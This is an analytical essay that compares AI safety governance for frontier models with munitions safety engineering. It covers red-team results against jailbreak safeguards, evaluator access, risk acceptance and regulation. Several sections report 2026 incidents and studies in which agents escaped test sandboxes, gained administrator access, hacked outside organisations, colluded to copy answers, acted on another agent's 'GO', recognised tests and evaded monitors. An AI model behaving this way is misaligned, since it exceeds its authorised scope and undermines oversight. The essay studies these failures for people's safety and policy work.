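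Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, issued in June, records a wider range of attacks on cyber safeguards. The September system card adds tests of Fable 5.1:

| Who attacked, and what | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public bounty hunters, Opus 4.8 with safeguards similar to Fable 5's | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two jailbreaks, each for a single simple task |
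| UK AI Security Institute, Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single harmful questions, then some steps of longer attacks, but no reliable way to complete them |
| Anthropic's automated attacker, Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | 5 per cent of tasks completed, against 57 per cent for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a testing company, Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours and over 6,500 requests | No complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone; four with help from a weaker model |
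| Gray Swan's automated attacker, Fable 5.1 | 200 harmful or dual-use questions | Useful information on two |

The 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak are encouraging but not conclusive. If finding one were a matter of chance, the true rate could still be as high as one every 330 hours or so, at 95 per cent confidence, and ten people could work that many hours in a week. The bounty hunters also could not run large automated attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. Real attackers may have more freedom, though they may also have less skill.

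The UK institute, a government body, warned against judging the safeguards' strength by the time its own work took, because it had to adapt its methods to long tasks. Anthropic expected the safeguards to hold up for "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". This claim is more modest and more believable than a claim of one failure in a million.

In the four sessions that ended in a working exploit, Trajectory Labs never gave Fable 5.1 the overall objective. It asked for pieces that Anthropic's rules allowed, and a second, less capable model supplied the critical steps. The classifiers had not really malfunctioned, since each request was permissible by itself. Fuze engineers do not face this problem, because nobody can combine harmless shells into an armed one.

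A bypass can also have political consequences. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that one jailbreak technique had prompted American export controls on the models, and that a new classifier blocked it in over 99 per cent of cases. That figure applies to a known technique and doesn't predict how the classifier would handle a new one. After the controls ended, Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to rate jailbreaks. The ratings would cover how much a jailbreak helps an attacker, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. They would resemble the military's severity categories more closely than a simple count of successes does, because a count treats a minor bypass like a universal one.

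### False refusals and costs

Blocking a harmless request is the AI counterpart of a dud. When Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced Fable 5 in June, the model's safeguards were triggering in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions on average. Some of those blocks were correct, so the rate of false refusals was lower, but biologists had enough harmless requests blocked that Anthropic acted. According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, the company cut biology blocks by about 85 per cent in August while still barring dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. A blocked user usually still gets an answer from the weaker model, but it may be of little use to someone who needed the stronger one.

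Secrecy affects this trade-off. Anthropic first made Fable 5's safeguards concerning the development of rival AI models invisible to users, then reversed the decision and apologised. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* quotes the announcement, in which the company explained that visible safeguards are easier to work around, so it would have to block more harmless requests to keep them robust. In nuclear weapons, a PAL code has to be secret, although the signal for a strong link does not. An AI classifier, like a PAL, has to resist people, but honest customers also need to know why it stopped them.

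Some safeguards now need less computation. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, published by Cunningham and colleagues in January 2026, reported a design that needed about one-fortieth of the computation of the baseline classifier and refused 0.05 per cent of production traffic. More thorough supervision still needs more computation. Constantin put the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20 per cent of computing.

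### Identity checks, access tiers and model weights

Vetted access is the AI control most like a military lock. Commanders can unlock one group of nuclear weapons without unlocking the rest. Similarly, Anthropic runs separate verification programmes for life sciences and cybersecurity, so it can relax the biology safeguards for a medical laboratory without relaxing the cyber ones. According to IT Brief New Zealand, cyber requests are further divided into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign, each with its own response. Anthropic also lets all its large business customers use Mythos 5.1, without open access to the model, through a product that scans their code and suggests repairs for a person to review.

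The published history of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2026) includes an October 2024 plan to judge applicants on their trustworthiness and on how beneficial their work is. These criteria resemble those used to screen people who work with nuclear weapons, but supervisors on a missile base can also watch their staff every day, while an AI developer sees only what a customer does with the model.

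The story of the Minuteman codes suggests that an inspector of such a programme should find out how many employees of an approved company share its access, who can add others, and whether someone could get in with a stolen password. If the company's junior staff can add users themselves, the developer's original check gives little protection.

A model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, need stronger protection than any single account. Anthropic's 2024 plan called for access to require approval from several people, a hardware security key and a written reason, and for permissions to expire. It also called for fake weights to bait intruders. Requiring several approvers is a modern form of the two-person rule, which also guards against an insider acting alone.

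The military two-person rule is stricter about the second person, who must understand the task well enough to notice a wrong act. A colleague who approves requests without reading them would not qualify. In May 2025, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and state-controlled insiders from the threats its security standard had to withstand, though it has since rewritten the policy. Use control on nuclear weapons is meant to stop such insiders, among others.

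The biggest difference is that a stolen bomb still has its coded lock inside, and some types disable themselves after too many wrong codes, while stolen model weights have no comparable lock. The classifier is a separate program on the developer's computers, so a thief can run the model without it, and can also retrain the model to stop refusing. When developers publish a model's weights, anyone can do the same without stealing them.

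### Less sensitive explosives and missing knowledge

A developer can build one kind of protection into a model's weights by keeping dangerous knowledge out of them. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025) by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Before training, they filtered the data in stages to remove text that would teach a model about biological threats, using a list of suspicious terms to pick out documents and a classifier to judge them.

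The filtered models had much less knowledge of the subject and did as well as before on unrelated tasks. When the researchers tried to restore the missing knowledge by retraining the models on biothreat-related text, the models resisted up to 10,000 training steps and 300 million tokens, or fragments of text. They were more than ten times as resistant as models treated with existing methods that developers apply after training, including unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge a model already has. Restoring suppressed knowledge is apparently much easier than teaching a model something it never learned.

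The protection also failed when the researchers supplied the missing information in documents alongside a question, as a search tool would. The models could still reason about that information and use it.

Filtering has a practical weakness because nobody can label billions of documents perfectly. A later paper, *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov et al., 2025), describes a method that handled labelling errors better than filtering did. It steered what a small model learned from labelled text into a designated part of the network, then deleted that part. Recovering the removed biology knowledge took seven times as many retraining steps as it did after a common unlearning method. The experiments used far smaller models than commercial ones, so the result may not hold for a model like Mythos.

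Filtering dangerous material out of a model's training data is similar to filling a bomb with a less sensitive explosive. The bomb still explodes when its fuze delivers a strong enough shock, and the model can still help when someone supplies the right documents. An approved laboratory could therefore restore some of the model's ability for its own work. Both protections also remain in place if the bomb or model is stolen. But an accident is unlikely to reproduce the effect of a working fuze, while an attacker can search for the missing documents. The protection from filtering therefore depends on how hard those documents are to find, which will vary greatly between subjects.

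Filtering training data works better for removing facts than skills. A developer may be able to leave out papers on how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but finding flaws in software depends on the same understanding of code that makes a model a good programmer. Filtering also removes abilities that customers value. In a biology exercise from the Mythos 5.2 system card, quoted by Mowshowitz, 13 of 16 participants in one scenario said they could not have finished within the 16 hours allowed without the model. This gives developers a commercial reason, and a fairly good scientific one, to restrict access to an ability rather than remove it.

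### Withholding the cryptography findings

Sometimes the danger is a discovery that a model has already made. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that their researchers, working separately on unreleased models, had found flaws in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography the internet relies on. The flaws do not affect the US standards agency's newer "post-quantum" standards, and the companies saw no immediate threat to the public.

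The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and restricted access to the findings. They are not publishing their methods or exactly when they made the discoveries. They have tightened security around their most capable models and are adding safeguards to stop both commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. Safeguards on internal models matter because a company's staff can often use more capable systems than the public can.

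Anthropic had been more open in July, when its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two new attacks in detail. One significantly weakened a proposed method for digital signatures, and the other worked only on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected a system in use, so publishing the details carried little risk, and it helped other researchers. The December findings, however, concern cryptography that people rely on now.

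Delay is a sensible aim for this secrecy, as it is for nuclear use control. The companies are giving defenders time to replace the weak cryptography, and they plan to move their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027. But nobody can recover a mathematical idea once it is out, and other researchers may find the same weakness without stealing anything. The two companies had found weaknesses separately, and they acknowledged in their statement that laboratories outside the United States are also doing such research.

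## Who reviews and accepts the risk of a new AI model

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, outsiders had tested the safeguards, but the decision was Anthropic's and no outside board had to approve it. Since then, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to let outside evaluators work inside their offices, though these evaluators cannot stop a release, and the European Union has gained powers over models already on the market.

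### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" and compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had started work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that the six staff have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools. Anthropic can require some redactions, but Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the company has no veto over METR's conclusions.

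METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. It had studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Such a speedup could make every other danger arrive sooner. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that METR could share its main conclusions freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the confidential details could help its competitors move faster. METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material, and it published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss.

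METR's access to the private version of Anthropic's August report did reveal details that the public could not have learned otherwise. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR found that the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

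OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, and its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from scores. Apollo Research will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour. Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, likened Goodfire's role to contract work.

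Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe the terms they accepted:

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff and period | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Six weeks from early December |
| Access | Internal tools, much as an employee has | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models, at least one of them internal only, with selected tests and transcripts |
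| Redactions | Anthropic may require some | OpenAI may request them for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request them for non-public material |
| Further limit on publication | No veto over conclusions | Nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo confirms it independently | No results about internal-only models |
| Power to stop a release | None | None | None |

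All three have the right to tell the public how redactions affected their conclusions, so readers can distinguish a finding of low risk from one that the evaluator could not support in public.

The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If Transluce found that an unreleased model deceived its developers, it could not publish the finding. It could still give the full version to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee, together with the full board, could delay a release.

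OpenAI also decides which Transluce staff may take part and whether to grant further access. Transluce said its access is not "employee-like", even though Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-level access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of that promise. Mowshowitz agreed, but he welcomed the choice of evaluators and pointed out that nobody had forced OpenAI to invite them.

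*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the seven principles OpenAI published for assessors in September include time to fix problems before publication. This is ordinary good practice for a security flaw, but when the finding is that a company's safety tests are poor, the delay mainly gives the company time to prepare its response.

Government institutes have tested models for longer. The US and UK AI safety institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet before its release on 22 October 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). Each ran its own tests, covering biology, cyberattacks, software development and the model's safeguards. Their technical report is dated 19 November, four weeks after the release. The institutes worked by agreement with the developer and had no power to block the release.

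### Who signs for the remaining risk

In the American armed forces, the rating of a risk determines how senior the official who accepts it must be. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, instead assigns the decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy. Staff experts draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The two officials then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They share the decision with the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of outside trustees who help to choose the directors, only after making it.

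The one exception is that the board and the Trust must both approve the report if Anthropic relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that its models add little to the danger other companies' models already pose. Who must approve the report therefore depends on the kind of argument Anthropic makes, and a very large risk does not by itself require more approvals than a small one.

When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, a system card described their tests. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months, not with each model, so the full report covering the two models came out in August. The July revision of the policy did not change who approves a report.

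The August report was fairly candid. According to a summary on the investment platform Webull, Anthropic disclosed that in at least 2.7 per cent of training episodes the models' written reasoning had accidentally affected their scores. This can teach a model to write reasoning that scores well. A data error had also taught Mythos 5 some bad behaviour that it was only supposed to flag. Anthropic said it caught and fixed this during training. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* listed another disclosure, a case in which unrestricted AI agents worked unmonitored with access to sensitive resources. Anthropic concluded that the benefits of its current releases outweighed the risks, but acknowledged that this could change as models improve.

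This is a formal risk acceptance in the military sense, because named officers decide to expose people to a known remaining risk. It is more public than most military risk acceptances, but it covers only some risks. The policy sets thresholds for known chemical and biological weapons, new weapons of those kinds, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research. It sets none for cyberattacks, although Anthropic restricts Mythos partly because it can carry them out. Anthropic handles that risk through other rules, so the people who accept that risk need not follow this procedure. OpenAI does rate models for cybersecurity, and on 1 September OpenAI itself decided that Astra had reached the highest level on its scale.

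Outside review comes too late to affect the decision. Under Anthropic's policy, the Risk Report goes to the board and the Trust after the chief executive has approved it, and outside reviewers receive it within a week of that. They then have 30 days to comment. METR (2026) reviewed part of the February report under this policy and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. Anthropic had relied on a survey of its staff, which METR thought provided little evidence, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, some of which appeared after the model concerned, Claude Opus 4.6, had been released. METR published its review in May, about three months after the model went on sale.

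Anthropic must commission an outside review only if the Trust asks for one, or if a report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. One way to cross that threshold is for two years' worth of normal AI progress to happen in one year, plausibly because of automation. Anthropic decides whether this has happened, so a review could be compulsory if it puts the speedup at "about 2" but not if it puts it at "less than 2". Anthropic invited METR anyway, but a company under more commercial pressure might not.

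GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes Anthropic's earlier, stricter commitment to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer stopped, less careful ones would set the pace. It now promises to delay only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model and cannot show that the catastrophic risk is contained.

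### What the law allows governments to do

The European Union has the strongest powers now in force. Since 2 August 2026, its AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their access to the market. The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. The Act does not require developers to get the Commission's approval before releasing a model, so these powers are closer to the Air Force safety chief's power to withdraw a weapon's certification than to the power to grant it.

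The Commission may soon use them. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month. Both companies had disclosed that AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing. If they are right, the Commission could act against a model on sale but not against a more capable one that a company uses internally.

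The United States has no comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, published in December 2026, describes three proposals in Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws. They differ in other ways:

| Proposal | Main difference | Status on 4 December 2026 |
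|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | No binding federal safety standards | Revised proposal, not law |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval required before the release of an advanced model | Proposal, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow; liability for harm to third parties | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

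The MONITOR Act comes closest to a weapon board that can refuse certification. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would not start for 18 months, during which Anthropic could release several models at its current pace. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for their models' "unintended actions" against third parties. Like the military's definition of a mishap, this wording fits an agent that breaks into the wrong server better than a model that competently helps an intruder.

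### Nobody to agree on the public's behalf

The Department of Defense buys and uses its weapons and accepts their risks. A representative of the users, who speaks for crews the weapon could kill, must agree to the more serious risks.

An AI developer accepts the risk of its own product on behalf of people outside the company. Customers can negotiate terms or choose another supplier, but a hospital that has never bought a model can do neither, even though an intruder could use one to break into its computers.

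Giving AI customers a role in the decision would not solve this, because they benefit from the model while other people may bear the harm. The missing representative would have to speak for people who do not use the model. The military arrangement has a similar gap, since nobody formally represents families living beneath an air-defence battery. The gap is bigger for AI, because almost anyone could be exposed to a cyberattack or biological attack that a model made possible.

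Anthropic's Trust is the nearest substitute. It can demand an outside review and must approve the reviewers, but the company needs its consent to accept a risk only in the marginal-risk case. Elected politicians can also ask questions. In a letter of 2 September, Rep. Casar's office (2026) complained that Anthropic had not released logs of several cybersecurity incidents or told Casar how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorised containers. Under the SAFE AI Act, government evaluators would already be inside the company.

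### Should a board be able to block a release?

METR's review of the February report is good evidence for a board whose decisions are binding. The reviewers found the report's argument inadequate, and a board with the power to withhold approval could have demanded a better one before anyone used the model. A board with authority over every developer would also address Anthropic's reason for abandoning its promise to pause, at least within one country. Anthropic itself says in its policy that outside bodies should probably govern all the leading developers and decide whether their safety arguments are adequate.

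The most obvious drawback is delay. Anthropic released versions of Fable in June, September and November 2026, while the Air Force's munitions board has only three scheduled meetings a year. Delaying a model also delays its benefits, including the help it could give defenders in finding flaws, and developers in other countries would not have to wait. Anthropic suggests letting one analysis cover a broad category of models, which would avoid a full review of each small update, but someone would have to decide when an update is large enough to need one.

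The need for secrecy partly supports making a review board's decisions binding. METR had to publish a conclusion without most of its best evidence, so readers have to trust that the conclusion is sound. Such a board, like the boards that review weapons, could act on secret evidence without first persuading the public. But the public would find it harder to tell whether the board was doing its job, and each additional person who sees the evidence could leak it.

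Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued that METR is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that Anthropic can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of these employees. Gyges argued that an auditor with such ties would probably have to step aside. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* partly answers this criticism, since METR accepts no payment for its assessments, although companies supply access and free use of their models. METR's November findings also contradicted the impression Anthropic had given the public, which one would not expect from a reviewer that served Anthropic's interests.

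A developer could not cut off a government board's access at will, but the board would hire from the same small group of experts. It would also be part of a government that buys AI and has already punished a supplier for its public criticism, which one federal court considered unlawful. A board with power over releases would need protection from both the agencies that want the models and the companies that sell them.

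An outside reviewer would also need a rule for when to say no. A fuze board has a limit of one in a million, whereas METR and Anthropic studied the same private evidence and still described a figure close to 2 differently. Until there are better measurements, companies could copy the Navy. Its board cannot veto a weapon, but the board's objections can send the decision to a more senior official. Anthropic could do this without waiting for a law if it required its own board and the Trust to approve any release to which an outside reviewer objects in writing. The review would have to come before the release.

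## Where the comparison with munitions fails for general-purpose AI

An inspector can open a fuze and check whether its barrier blocks the explosive. A general-purpose model has no such barrier, because the same weights that answer a student's question may also help a hacker.

### No single function and no safe state

The designers of a munition know what it is for, so they can list the ways it might explode too early or in the wrong place. They can also keep it in a state where the fuze can't set it off. The developer of a general-purpose model can't complete a similar list of the ways the model might cause harm, because users keep finding new tasks for it.

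Refusing a request is not a safe state either. A model that refuses to help a hospital's security staff during a cyberattack may leave patients in danger. Switching the model off keeps it from helping an attacker but also cuts off every other customer.

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who works on AI, offered a partial answer in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*. She proposed borrowing from self-driving cars the "operational design domain", a written description of the conditions in which a system is meant to work. A model that only summarises a hospital's discharge letters has one function, and if it fails, a doctor can write the summary instead. This is good advice for the hospital but less useful to a developer that sells the same model to hospitals, banks and millions of individuals.

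### The agents that left their tests in 2026

AI agents entered other people's computer systems during several tests that became public in 2026. The testers had reduced or removed the usual safeguards to measure how well the agents could find and exploit security flaws.

The largest case was at OpenAI in July. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company's agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of its research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were being tested on 898 tasks, 198 of which no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents that were supposed to work separately began to exchange messages, and 93 per cent of the tasks they discussed were among those 198. Many of these agents were looking for answers to copy.

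Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) reported that, out of tens of thousands of agents, roughly 1,200 found one another and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated separately and found that the agents often recognised that the attack had nothing to do with their assignment, but most carried on. Some refused to take part. A handful considered alerting OpenAI, but none did.

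Anthropic then searched its own records and found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, according to ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026). The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner had left the connection open. In September, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) added a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

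The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately allowed internet access in its tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the most serious run, it tried to get malicious code into software that an outsider maintained. AISI (2026) reported that the incident caused no real-world harm.

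It is not obvious whether to call these events malfunctions, mishaps or competent pursuit of a task:

| | OpenAI | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did something malfunction? | The isolation failed, but the agents' hacking skills worked | The testers had set up the environment wrongly, but the models' skills worked | The internet connection worked as intended |
| Did the testers intend the intrusion? | No | No | No |
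| Was the agent pursuing its task? | It pursued a passing score by cheating | Yes, but on real systems | Yes, but by means outside the task's scope |

"Malfunction" is the least useful of the three descriptions. OpenAI found that this kind of cheating had increased during training and that training had rewarded it, so the fault was in what the company had taught the model. Similarly, in the Tornado shootdown, Patriot's computer correctly applied faulty criteria. Many agents also kept attacking on the false assumption that the scoring program would check how they had found an answer, so the extra intrusion could not have improved their scores.

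Anthropic's first account of its own incidents came closest to "competent pursuit of a task". The company said the models "did what their evaluation asked" and in most cases wrongly believed that the environment was not real. This resembles the interceptor that followed a false track and hit an American F/A-18. But the older models continued after finding evidence that they had reached the internet, while the newest one stopped. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blamed poor operational security, as well as the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

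The AISI case supports this harsher view. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the test and found that the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies gave similar results, and no fuze has had a fault like this.

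"Mishap" fits fairly well, since the definition in MIL-STD-882E depends on whether people intended the harm, and the testers did not. The model's own reasoning makes no difference. The word fits less well with the standard's list of harms, which includes damage to property but does not mention stolen private data. It would also not fit if a customer had ordered the same attack, even if the model had taken the same steps.

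These incidents also support weapons engineers' habit of assuming that software will fail. AISI concluded that test environments must prevent harm regardless of whether the models "behave as expected". AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had restricted internet access and added live monitoring. OpenAI had monitors that would have alerted its staff more than a day before the breach of Hugging Face, but it was not running them on these tests. It now expects staff to pause the activity behind a severe alert if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This gives a model on the company's own computers something like a safe state, provided staff can still stop it.

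### Text in place of physical conditions

A shell's fuze senses spin physically, so nobody can make it sense spin by sending a message. A model learns about its situation mainly from text, which may be false even if nobody is attacking it. For example, Anthropic's own testers gave its models false information.

In the OpenAI case, one agent hesitated because its instructions did not cover attacks on a real company. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued. A fuze board would have rejected that signal because any agent on the message board could send it.

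Developers can have a separate program hold the keys to a computer system and release them only when a person approves, so that nothing the model reads or writes can unlock the system. The program must be outside the agent's reach, because the agents at OpenAI obtained administrator access to some of the systems meant to contain them. OpenAI has since added network controls designed to stop a single compromised task from opening a route to the internet by itself.

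This answer works better for actions than for knowledge. An agent can't change anything on a server without access to it, but once a model has explained how to make a weapon, the reader already has the information.

### Ten thousand attempts

Attackers can try a model's safeguards thousands of times and change their approach after each failure, whereas repeated lightning strikes on a weapon do not adapt to its safeguards.

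A safeguard with failure rate *p* survives *n* independent attempts with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, just as a weapon part survives *n* tests. If it fails on average once in 10,000 attempts, the chance that it survives 10,000 attempts is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent, so attackers have about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

| Number of attempts | Safeguard that fails once in 10,000 | Safeguard that fails once in 1,000,000 |
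|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 per cent | 0.001 per cent |
| 1,000 | 9.5 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| 10,000 | 63 per cent | 1 per cent |
| 100,000 | Over 99.99 per cent | 9.5 per cent |

A shell is fired once, so its failure rate per launch describes most of the danger to its crew. The failure rate of an AI safeguard means little without the number of times people will try to defeat it. To keep the chance that any of 10,000 attempts succeeds below 1 in 1,000, a developer would need a safeguard that fails no more than about once in 10 million attempts.

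Attackers improve their chances by learning from failed attempts. Suppose, for illustration, that what they learn doubles the safeguard's failure rate after every 1,000 unsuccessful attempts. They would then have a 63 per cent chance of success after about 3,400 attempts, and a 95 per cent chance before 5,000. But attempts can also depend on one another in a way that favours the defender, so the number of different ideas matters more than the number of messages. A filter that blocks a request once may block it every time, so 10,000 copies of the same request could amount to only one real attempt.

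Developers can limit attempts, as some coded locks on nuclear weapons do. If a developer closed an account after ten blocked requests, an attacker would have about a 0.1 per cent chance of defeating the safeguard with each account in this example. The attacker would need a thousand accounts to make 10,000 attempts, and identity checks could make that many accounts difficult to get. The limit would also shut out some honest researchers whose work resembles an attack.

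Defenders learn too. The British government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that testers found a way past the safeguards of every system they examined. But the time they needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between two generations of models, roughly a 40-fold increase. The extra time helps if the developer is watching and can stop the attack.

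### Copies that nobody can recall

The US Air Force's chief of safety can withdraw a weapon's certification, and crews can then leave the remaining weapons in their depots. A developer that discovers a dangerous ability in a model a year after publishing its weights can warn people, but it can't recall the copies or restrict their use again. People who have downloaded the weights can copy them as often as they like, and they don't have to install a later version with better safeguards.

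Models that stay on the developer's computers compare more favorably with munitions. The developer can change the safeguards for all its customers on the same day, whereas the Navy spent decades making its munitions less sensitive. Copying becomes irreversible only when the weights leave those computers through publication or theft.

Before publishing weights, a developer could test the model with every removable safeguard off and try to retrain it, since some users will do the same. The results could become outdated, because someone may later find a better way to use the same weights. But if the developer keeps the weights private, outside researchers and defenders can't study or adapt them.

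Another answer is to prepare for the spread of the capability. In her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, AI policy researcher Helen Toner argued for using the "adaptation buffer", the time between a capability's first appearance in a leading model and its wide availability. OpenAI expects many outside models, including open ones, to match its agents' abilities soon. According to Axios, more than 100 companies have warned of a "limited window" to prepare for such attacks. A buffer is useful only if defenders repair their systems during it, and the developer can't make them do that.

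### Tests that a model can recognise

A fuze responds to acceleration on a test range as it would in a war, but an AI model may behave differently when it suspects it is being tested. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warned that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96 per cent of runs in one pre-release test. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading it.

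A model can consider that it may be in a test without changing its behaviour as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a forum post by cheema (2026), discusses a narrower measure from Anthropic's own audit of Mythos 5.2. In 43 per cent of transcripts, evidence from the model's internal activity linked its awareness of a test to a specific choice. For three other recent Claude models, the figure was between 32 and 36 per cent. The post criticises Anthropic for giving little indication of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse. Without that information, nobody can tell how far good test results overstate the model's safety.

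A model can also mistake the real world for a simulation, which can be just as serious. In the AISI incident, Mythos 5 reasoned that real people were part of a simulation. More realistic tests would not solve that problem, because the model was already dealing with the real world.

Developers can also monitor a model while it works, so that less depends on tests before release. AISI tried this with a monitor that had access to an agent's actions but not its reasoning. In the least secure simulated environment, 45 per cent of the escapes that Mythos 5.2 attempted succeeded without an alarm, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. The model, whose safeguards AISI had turned off, refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so it escaped undetected in about 16 per cent of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions, which suggests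 that monitoring still works best when an attack takes a lot of effort.

Test results can still be useful if evaluators weigh good and bad behaviour differently. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation. Good behaviour deserves less weight when the model has recognised the test. In AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which drew on 25 interviews, experts disagreed about whether scenarios designed to tempt a model into misbehaving provide any meaningful evidence.

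Engineers have dealt with products that could detect when they were being tested, though none were munitions. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests, and outside researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road. AI developers can similarly compare a model's test results with its behaviour in ordinary use. This comparison is harder for rare, catastrophic acts, because developers can't wait for one to happen.

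### A model that only gives advice

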